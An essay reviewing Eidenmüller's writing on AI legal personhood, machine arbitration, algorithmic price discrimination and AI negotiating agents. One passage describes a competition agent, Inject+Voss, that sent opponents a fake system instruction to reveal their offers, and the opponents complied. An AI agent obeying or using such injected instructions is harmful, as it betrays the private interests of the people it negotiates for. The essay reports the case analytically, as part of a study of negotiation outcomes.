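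This reasoning also weakens Eidenmüller's conditional thesis. A utilitarian society would make robots legal persons only if that raised welfare, and a utilitarian would oppose it if it mainly left victims uncompensated and made manufacturers careless.

Recent writers on both sides argue largely in Wagner's practical terms. Brensing (2026), an independent researcher with the AGI Rights Project, argues in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* that existing law cannot satisfactorily attribute some actions of autonomous systems to a developer, operator or user. Brensing proposes limited personhood as a tool for governing such systems while nobody knows whether they are conscious. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) likewise treats personhood as something societies have invented and revised to meet new circumstances.

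Against them, the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *People and Persons* (2026) denies that cognitive power alone justifies legal personality. It prefers strict liability shared by the producers and users of AI, like the common law's rule for keepers of dangerous animals, perhaps with compulsory insurance and a review before release. This answers much of Brensing's worry, because gaps in responsibility arise mainly where a victim must prove that someone was careless. Under shared strict liability, producers and users owe compensation without that proof. If no producer or user can be found, legal personality for the robot would help the victim only if the robot had assets or insurance.

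### Arbitration by machine

A machine could serve as an arbitrator without being a legal person, and Eidenmüller is much more open to machines in that role. In an arbitration, the parties agree to take their dispute to a private tribunal instead of a court, and the tribunal's decision, called an award, binds them. In *What is an Arbitration?*, Eidenmüller and Varesis (2020) argue that arbitration does not by definition require human control or even human input, and that the law should eventually permit fully AI-powered arbitration.

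They break an arbitration down into three functions: an independent and impartial third party takes part, someone manages the process, and the process ends in an award. Suppose a buyer refuses to pay €80,000 for machine parts it says are faulty. An AI system with no ties to either side could set deadlines, call for inspection reports, put each side's claims to the other and decide, with reasons, that the buyer owes €60,000. If it performs these tasks as a human arbitrator would, on a functional view it has conducted an arbitration.

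Eidenmüller and Varesis's post of the same title explains that arbitration developed with human arbitrators because there was no other kind in the twentieth century. They think machines could make more rational, consistent and unbiased decisions. They also accept that the concept of arbitration is "normatively loaded", since it reflects what scholars, practitioners and lawmakers believe arbitration to be. This is a large concession, because the functional argument is incomplete if those people believe that a party to an arbitration should have a human being hear the case.

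### Enforcement abroad and competition between states

Companies choose arbitration largely because they can enforce an award in other countries. Under the New York Convention of 1958, courts in more than 170 jurisdictions enforce foreign awards and may refuse only on limited grounds. Eidenmüller and Varesis think the convention can cover awards made by machines. Its text supports their view, since it nowhere requires a human and, as Bell notes, uses the word "arbitrator" only twice.

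National laws are more restrictive. Dutch law, for example, allows only natural persons to serve as arbitrators. In the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Debate* (2026), Pietro Ortolani, a professor of digital conflict resolution, points out that courts in such a country could set aside a machine's award, which would give courts elsewhere a ground for refusing to enforce it. Parties who want a machine arbitrator would therefore hold their arbitration under a law that allows one.

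Eidenmüller and Varesis expect states to compete for this business and think the competition would be beneficial. They predict that common law countries will have an advantage because their case law gives machine learning systems more to learn from. The evidence so far is mixed. Bell reports experiments in Singapore, a common law country, but also outside the common law world in Guangzhou, China, where an arbitration commission uses AI to recommend decisions. Most international commercial awards are unpublished, so systems that learn from past awards have little material in any country.

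In the same year Armour and Eidenmüller predicted a "race to the bottom" in the law of self-driving companies. Eidenmüller can consistently fear that race while welcoming competition in arbitration law, because lax company law endangers outsiders who never chose it, whereas the parties to an arbitration agree to the law that governs them. But this distinction holds only when the parties really agree, and a customer who clicks through a seller's terms has hardly chosen an arbitrator.

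### Bias, reasons and public policy

A court may refuse to enforce an award if the tribunal was not the one the parties agreed on, but parties who agreed on a machine cannot object on this ground. A court may also refuse to enforce an award that violates its own country's public policy, which courts interpret narrowly to cover conflicts with fundamental ideas of morality and justice. In a speech in October 2025, Bell set out how a machine's award might still violate public policy.

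One objection to machine arbitrators is that they may be biased. A system trained on past awards that favour companies over consumers may keep favouring companies, and researchers have found that language models gave worse advice when a name suggested that the person was a Black woman. Bell accepts that humans are biased too, but he thinks their bias is easier to correct and easier to detect, for instance from the questions an arbitrator asks. Yet bias may be easier to detect in a machine, because a tester can give it the same claim many times and change only the parties' names, which nobody can do with a human arbitrator. The losing party, however, may not have access to the system to run such a test.

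A losing party also needs reasons to know whether it can challenge the award. AI systems can write fluent reasons, but these may not reflect how they reached the result. Human arbitrators also justify decisions after making them, and the United Nations model law on arbitration lets parties agree to do without reasons, so a lack of reasons does not always invalidate an award. Reasons that look sound but played no part in the decision may be worse than none, because they can mislead the court that reviews it.

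Bell finds "some force" in a further objection, that public confidence in justice depends on human decision-makers who can feel empathy and answer for what they decide. He does not conclude that courts should always refuse machine awards, because he thinks much depends on how far the parties agreed to delegate the decision and on the kind of dispute. On the kind of dispute, he can quote Eidenmüller and Varesis themselves, who thought machines suitable for simple money claims and tax disputes, but did not think the systems of 2020 could properly handle cases that depend on social or economic considerations absent from the documents.

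### AI arbitrators in practice

Institutions have so far kept a human in charge. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division, the ICDR, introduced an AI arbitrator for documents-only construction disputes. The system drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews and validates it. *The Algorithmic Arbitrator* (2026), an article in the *Journal of International Arbitration*, recommends AI as sole decision-maker only in small pilots for standardised, low-value disputes, with a human check on legality. Eidenmüller and Varesis go much further and defend arbitration without human input.

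One weakness of human review is that outsiders can rarely tell how much reviewing the human did. Bell describes *LaPaglia v Valve*, in which a video game customer asked a federal court in California to set aside an award because the arbitrator had allegedly outsourced it to AI. The arbitrator had issued the 29-page award 15 days after the last written submission, apparently on the day he was due to leave for the Galápagos. The customer's evidence included a ChatGPT assessment that a passage was probably AI-generated. The court had not yet ruled when Bell spoke.

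Federico Ast, who founded the online dispute service Kleros, argues in the Kluwer Arbitration Blog debate that the wrong in such cases is deception. Parties who bargained for human judgment get only the arbitrator's signature, just as they would if the arbitrator had signed an intern's draft. If both sides knowingly choose a machine, he would mostly hold them to that choice. The arbitrator Sophie Nappert doubts that a machine can reason in the legal sense, because reasoning is closely tied to knowledge, which requires someone who knows. Eidenmüller made a similar argument in 2017. Nappert adds that the parties' consent can override the convention's procedural grounds for refusal but not public policy.

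### Guessing, judging and consent

Eidenmüller has also recently criticized Ast's company, Kleros, which submits disputes to a crowd of jurors who stake cryptocurrency. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a reward, and the others lose part of their stake. Kleros regards the outcome as binding arbitration, but Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel disagree in *Guessing Is Not Judging* (2026).

Kleros relies on an idea from the game theorist Thomas Schelling. Two people who must meet in New York without communicating may both pick Times Square at noon, because it stands out. Kleros assumes that the fair outcome of a dispute stands out in the same way. Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel reply that parties usually settle when the right answer is obvious, and that jurors who expect others to share a prejudice have a reason to vote in line with it. They argue that even a system that always reached the correct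 result would not produce arbitral awards, because arbitrators must look for the best-justified answer through independent judgment, deliberation and reasons.

They do not discuss AI arbitrators, but their test is hard to combine with the 2020 essay, in which a machine qualified because it could perform an arbitrator's functions. Under their test, how the machine reaches the result also matters. A program that predicts from past cases how a court would rule would fail, however accurate it is, because it is guessing, while one that weighs the arguments might pass, if machines can weigh arguments at all.

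In 2017 Eidenmüller was "deeply sceptical" that machines could help with regulatory problems that require intricate value judgments, and he quoted Goethe's line that man alone distinguishes, chooses and judges. Yet in the same article he welcomed the prospect of "robo-judges". He cited a study of 150,000 American felony cases in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that using machine learning to decide which defendants to release before trial could cut the jail population by 25 per cent without any increase in crime. Release before trial depends largely on a forecast, and a dispute over the price of faulty machine parts may also involve few value judgments. Many other commercial disputes do require them, because they depend on whether someone acted reasonably or in good faith.

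Eidenmüller does not reconcile these positions in the works discussed here. Consent is the obvious way to do so, since legislation binds everyone and an arbitrator binds only those who agreed. Consent could make a machine arbitrator legitimate where a machine legislator would not be, but it cannot turn the machine's decision into a judgment. If two companies agree to settle a dispute by tossing a coin, the agreement may bind them, but the result is not an award. Eidenmüller also denies that Kleros users receive an award, even though they consent.

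Eidenmüller held in 2017 that machines cannot follow rules. If that is right, they cannot look for the best-justified answer either, and their decisions are not awards, just as the votes on Kleros are not. But if machines can make awards, then responding reliably to rules and arguments is enough for judging, and he can no longer base his epistemological argument against robot personality on the premise that machines only handle symbols.

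## How firms can use algorithms against consumers and in negotiations

Eidenmüller is much more suspicious of software that sets a shop's prices than of machine arbitrators, because the software serves the shop's interests, while any arbitrator should be neutral between the parties. In *Down by Algorithms?*, Wagner and Eidenmüller (2019) ask what happens when a business knows at least as much about its customers as they know about themselves. They grant that customers can benefit, for example when a good recommendation spares them a search through hundreds of products. But a firm that knows its customers' weaknesses has a reason to exploit them, and competition may push it to do so if its rivals already do.

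In a summary of the article, Wagner names three practices that worry him and Eidenmüller: charging each customer the most they will pay, exploiting errors of judgment, and shaping what people want. Algorithms can also reinforce prejudice against particular groups. Wagner and Eidenmüller mostly leave that aside, because they would object to the three practices even without discrimination.

### Personalised prices

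Suppose three buyers value a pair of earphones at €10, €8 and €6, and each pair costs €4 to make. If the seller must charge everyone the same, its most profitable price is €8. Two people buy, the seller makes a profit of €8, and the buyer who values the earphones at €10 gets them for €2 less. If the seller knows the most each buyer will pay, it can charge €10, €8 and €6. All three buy, the profit rises to €12, and the buyers gain nothing.

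The total gain has risen from €10 to €12, because the person who values the earphones at €6 now gets them too. A welfarist should approve, at least if collecting the data costs less than €2. Wagner and Eidenmüller find it unclear whether such pricing is inefficient, but they are sure it raises a problem of distributive justice.

Their conclusion about efficiency changes if buyers misjudge what they are buying. Bar-Gill (2019), in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination*, imagines two people who would each visit a health club once a month. One knows this, while the other believes he will go every week and is therefore willing to pay more. An algorithm's estimate of how much he will pay reflects his mistake as well as his real preferences. In the earphones example, suppose the third buyer would still pay €6 but the earphones are really worth only €3 to him. He loses €3 on the purchase and the seller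 gains €2, so the sale makes society €1 poorer.

| | Seller's profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price of €8 | €8 | €2 | €10 |
| Personalised prices | €12 | €0 | €12 |
| Personalised prices, third buyer mistaken | €12 | −€3 | €9 |

All these figures assume a seller with market power. If a rival sold the same earphones for €5, nobody would pay €10. Real sellers also know less than the one in the example. Bar-Gill cites a study by Aniko Hannak and colleagues, who used data from 300 consumers on 16 shopping and travel sites. They found personalisation on nine of the sites, with price differences of hundreds of dollars in some cases. The study shows that some sites treat customers differently, but not that any site can work out the most each customer would pay.

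Wagner and Eidenmüller want sellers to warn customers clearly when a price is personalised, and customers to have a right to refuse such pricing. The value of that right depends on the price a customer gets after refusing. If only the keenest buyer refuses, the seller can set its standard price at €10 and she gains nothing. If all three refuse, the seller has to choose one price for everyone, and its best choice is again €8. The right therefore protects people only if many of them use it, and those who expect a discount have little reason to do so.

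Warnings seem to change behaviour. In *Bargaining with Algorithms*, Porat ran an experiment in which people could buy gift cards over several rounds at prices that depended on their earlier choices. Participants sometimes declined a card worth more to them than its price, and they did so more often when they knew how the pricing worked. Declining could be a sensible tactic, since it might lower the price in the next round. Participants with data rights blocked the collection of their data when they bought and allowed it when they declined, so the seller's records consisted mostly of refusals. The warning helped people to bargain, but it also led them to miss some purchases from which both sides would have gained.

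Since 2022, European Union law has required online traders to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price. Traders need not say by how much, or what other customers pay, and consumers have no general right to refuse personalised pricing. Data protection law lets people object to profiling for direct marketing, but whether a price counts as marketing is debatable.

American law protects consumers less. Grochowski points out in *Algorithmic Price Fairness* that neither US contract law nor US consumer protection law has ever recognised a general right to identical prices. Charging different prices can be illegal if it harms competing businesses or violates civil rights statutes, but The Capitol Forum's *The Political Economy of Widespread Algorithmic Retail Price Discrimination* finds no clear prohibition that protects ordinary shoppers. Some states have acted on their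 own, including New York, which began requiring a warning in 2025.

Bar-Gill would go further and consider personalised price caps. A cap of €3 for the mistaken buyer would prevent the sale, since the earphones cost €4 to make. But the regulator would need to know what each product is really worth to each person, which would be hard for any authority to find out. His milder proposal is personalised disclosure, which might require a health club to tell a member how often he came last year. Eidenmüller is wary of tailoring law to individuals at all. In the abstract of *Why Personalized Law?*, listed in his *Selected Publications*, he argues that the best justification for personalised law is welfarism, which he rejects, and that the state should concentrate on controlling "wild" personalisation by powerful companies.

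### Exploited biases and shaped preferences

A seller can also use an algorithm to find the moment when a customer is likely to make a bad decision. Wagner and Eidenmüller mention people who misjudge the long-term effects of a complicated contract or lack willpower. In testimony to the US Senate, Hepner (2026) described technology that reacts when a customer moves the cursor to close a browser window, and said that some critics speak of "pain point pricing".

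Wagner and Eidenmüller propose letting consumers withdraw from contracts that a firm obtained by exploiting their biases, and they note that many jurisdictions already have a right of withdrawal. In the EU, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. A right that requires no reason is more practical than one limited to cases of exploitation, because customers can rarely prove what an algorithm did to them. The American federal cooling-off rule covers door-to-door sales but not online ones.

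A 14-day right to withdraw helps a consumer who buys a watch late at night and regrets it the next morning. It does little for someone who joins a health club expecting to go every week, because that optimism will probably outlast the 14 days.

Wagner and Eidenmüller's more philosophical worry is that targeted advertising and recommendations shape people's preferences, locking them into a life determined by their own past choices and those of similar customers. Suppose a woman buys two crime novels, and the shop then shows her little else. She enjoys each book she buys but never discovers that she would have loved poetry. Economists have trouble describing this harm because they usually measure welfare by how well people satisfy their preferences. If the shop helped to create the preference, the woman's satisfaction is weaker evidence that the shop has done her any good. This gives Eidenmüller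 a better argument against welfarism than the joy of driving does, because more precise measurement would not remove the problem.

Friends, teachers and bookshop displays also shape what people want, so it is hard to say when influence becomes objectionable. The evidence mostly concerns what people choose rather than what they want. Schleef (2026) had people choose between lotteries that stood in for products with different customer ratings. They tended to pick lotteries near the top of the list, and a platform's recommendation algorithm led them to ones with lower expected values. Rankings can therefore steer people towards worse options, but the experiment does not show that rankings change what people want.

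The remedy here is a right to opt out of targeting. The EU's Digital Services Act partly provides this right by requiring the largest platforms to offer at least one recommendation system that does not use profiling. California, Colorado, Virginia and other American states let residents opt out of targeted advertising, but generally not out of recommendations based on a shop's own sales records. An opt-out also depends on people noticing the problem, and they may mistake a narrowing choice of books for good service.

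Wagner and Eidenmüller's remedies all require customers to read a warning, cancel a contract or change a setting. Software could do much of this for them. In *Can Consumers Roar Back?*, Ben-Shahar (2025) suggests that AI agents acting for consumers could make compulsory disclosures redundant and manipulative web design harmless. The agents might also form buyers' cartels that push prices below sellers' costs.

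### The AI negotiator

Eidenmüller is less hopeful about what happens when both sides have software. *Game Over* (Eidenmüller 2024) starts from two standard concepts of negotiation theory. A party's best alternative to an agreement is what it will do if the talks fail. The bargaining range lies between the worst terms each side would accept. Suppose the owner of a used machine has another offer of €80, and the buyer could get an equally good machine elsewhere for €100. Any price between €80 and €100 leaves both better off.

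Usually neither side knows the other's limit, and both have a reason to lie about their own. If the seller can falsely convince the buyer that she has another offer of €95, she will get at least €95. Bluffing takes time and can prevent a deal that would have suited both.

Eidenmüller expects AI to make it much easier to see the range of prices that both sides would accept. Software can check public information in seconds and infer people's interests from their behaviour. He thinks it can also detect lies from facial movements, though this doesn't work on a party who sends an agent. If both sides can see that the range runs from €80 to €100, they may quickly agree on €90, the midpoint, because it is a focal point in Schelling's sense.

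He doubts that many negotiations will end this way, because large companies will be better informed. They can spread the cost of specialised software over thousands of similar deals, and they have the data to train it. If a buyer knows that the seller would accept €80, and the seller knows nothing about the buyer's limit, the buyer can offer €81. Eidenmüller cites game theorists who found that the better-informed player can take almost all of the gain from a deal. Their models concern patient players who bargain repeatedly and can build a reputation for toughness, so the models fit a supermarket chain's bargaining with its many suppliers better than a single sale.

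Even with perfect information on both sides, a powerful company could shift the bargaining range. Eidenmüller compares the weaker party to a chess player who can only choose how to be checkmated. Suppose the buyer persuades the seller's other bidder to withdraw, leaving the seller with a next best offer of €70. The range now runs from €70 to €100, so an even split gives the seller €85, which is €5 less than before.

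AI matters less to this part of the argument than the essay suggests. Large buyers could weaken their suppliers' alternatives long before they had algorithms, because they have market power. Software may make it easier for them to find other suppliers, but it also makes it easier for suppliers to find other buyers. If the seller's agent finds an offer of €90 from another buyer, the middle of the bargaining range rises to €95.

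In an interview for *HL Influencers*, a podcast by the law firm Hogan Lovells, Eidenmüller said that markets must stay competitive so that people frustrated with one company's chatbot can go elsewhere. He would also consider drastic antitrust measures against some big technology companies, a change of emphasis from his 2021 book with Wagner, which preferred private law to antitrust. He wants AI tools to be more or less free for everyone, and he criticised the EU's AI Act for restricting some useful applications while doing too little about some harmful ones. His longer companion essay, *The Advent of the AI Negotiator* (2025), also treats the outcome as less settled. He expects a huge net benefit to society but thinks that who wins depends crucially on the laws that govern the market for AI applications.

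### Walmart's chatbot

Eidenmüller's main example is Walmart, which in 2022 began to renegotiate supplier contracts with a chatbot from the Californian company Pactum. Walmart wanted discounts for early payment, or more time to pay without a discount. In return, suppliers could get a notice period of 30, 60 or 90 days instead of Walmart being able to end their contracts immediately. Walmart also offered some suppliers the prospect of higher sales in exchange for lower prices. The chatbot led suppliers through a fixed menu of such options.

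It reached agreement with 64 per cent of the participating suppliers. Walmart reported that it saved an average of 1.5 per cent on the spending under negotiation and extended payment terms to an average of 35 days. Eidenmüller thinks the suppliers must have felt that they were ticking boxes. He concedes that the menu left some room for mutual gain, since a supplier might value a notice period more than the discount it gave up. Walmart also lacked some information, and used the options to learn what its suppliers wanted.

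The trial covered 89 of more than 100,000 contracts, so it shows little more than that a company can automate simple renegotiations. It had no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether human buyers would have obtained better terms. More than a third of the suppliers did not agree, so they do not seem to have been powerless. Even small savings for Walmart can matter to a supplier, since one with a profit margin of 5 per cent would give up almost a third of its profit by cutting its prices by 1.5 per cent. The reported figures do not include what the notice periods were worth to the suppliers, so they do not show whether Walmart took most of the gain.

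The practice has since spread. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone now use AI agents to handle large numbers of supplier deals.

### Testing the forecast

A competition between AI agents provides much more evidence. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) had 278 people from more than 40 countries write instructions for negotiating agents. The 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations over furniture prices, a rental contract or a job. A language model rated the instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (pressing one's own interests firmly).

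Warm agents earned fewer points per deal than cold agents but did better overall because they reached more deals. Dominant agents claimed more value, but their talks lasted longer and failed more often. MIT Sloan describes an agent instructed to use "ruthless tactics" that struggled to claim value because other agents so often walked away. Eidenmüller worries about people who cannot walk away, and hard bargaining works better against them.

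One result does contradict his claim that machines, unlike humans, do not make mistakes. In the competition, an agent called Inject+Voss sent its opponents a message disguised as a system instruction. The message told them to list their offers from opening to final and said that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. Opponents complied, and the agent was among the best at claiming value. A small supplier could try the same trick on a large company's agent, though a fixed menu like Walmart's leaves less to exploit.

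The competition cannot show whether large firms will win, because the agents met in single encounters with no humans present, and their designers competed through written instructions, without the private data and market power that Eidenmüller considers decisive. It does show how much good instructions can help. The winner, NegoMate, was instructed to work out its objectives, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before every negotiation, and a consumer could give an agent the same instructions.

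Eidenmüller assumed that consumers and small businesses would have only generic tools like the free version of ChatGPT. But by 2026, ordinary consumers could get personal agents that compare offers and make purchases for a small monthly fee. Generic tools can also help a good deal. *AI meets Negotiation Expertise* reports a study of 120 experienced negotiators in simulated business deals. Buyers gained 48.2 per cent more value than their counterparts when only the buyers had a language model, and sellers gained 40.6 per cent more when only they had one. When both sides used one effectively, joint gains were 84.4 per cent higher than in traditional negotiations.

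Specialised software may still have an advantage in bargaining. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and custom-built statistical agents in the same bargaining games. The custom agents gained the most, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

Large firms can also decide whose software takes part. Amazon and other companies have used lawsuits and technical barriers against shopping agents, and INSEAD Knowledge warns that powerful clients could impose their choice of negotiating agent on smaller partners. Eidenmüller's forecast therefore looks doubtful if it rests on large firms having much better AI models, but stronger if it rests on their data and control over access.

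### Who should pay whom

Eidenmüller has applied the same bargaining analysis to his own university, Oxford. In *Wrong Way Round*, a December 2025 post on the Oxford Faculty of Law's blog, he argues that AI companies should pay leading universities to use their products. Oxford gives its students and staff ChatGPT Edu, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for universities. The contract is confidential, but he infers that Oxford pays for the product.

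Eidenmüller estimates that about 31,700 people at Oxford will actively use OpenAI's tool and that each will get $120 to $240 in benefit a year, or roughly $4 million to $8 million in total. OpenAI gets a famous customer to show to other universities and governments, and it learns how people use its product across many disciplines. He thinks this could bring OpenAI tens of millions of dollars over several years, and that the share attributable to Oxford probably exceeds Oxford's own benefit. Since neither side can make the deal without the other, he would split the total gain evenly. He compares the payment to what companies spend to put their names on business schools and stadiums.

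Whether OpenAI should pay Oxford depends on how much OpenAI gains, which nobody has measured. Suppose Oxford gains $6 million a year and OpenAI gains $10 million. An even split would give each $8 million, so OpenAI would owe Oxford $2 million. If OpenAI gains only $2 million, an even split would give each $4 million, and Oxford would owe OpenAI $2 million.

Each side's alternatives also matter, as they do in *Game Over*. Eidenmüller points out that Oxford could turn to a competitor, run open-source models on its own computers, limit what it uses the tool for, or leave and say publicly why. If Google offers something nearly as good, Oxford gains much less than $6 million by choosing OpenAI, which strengthens his case for a payment. But OpenAI could also find another famous university to advertise its product, which weakens his case.
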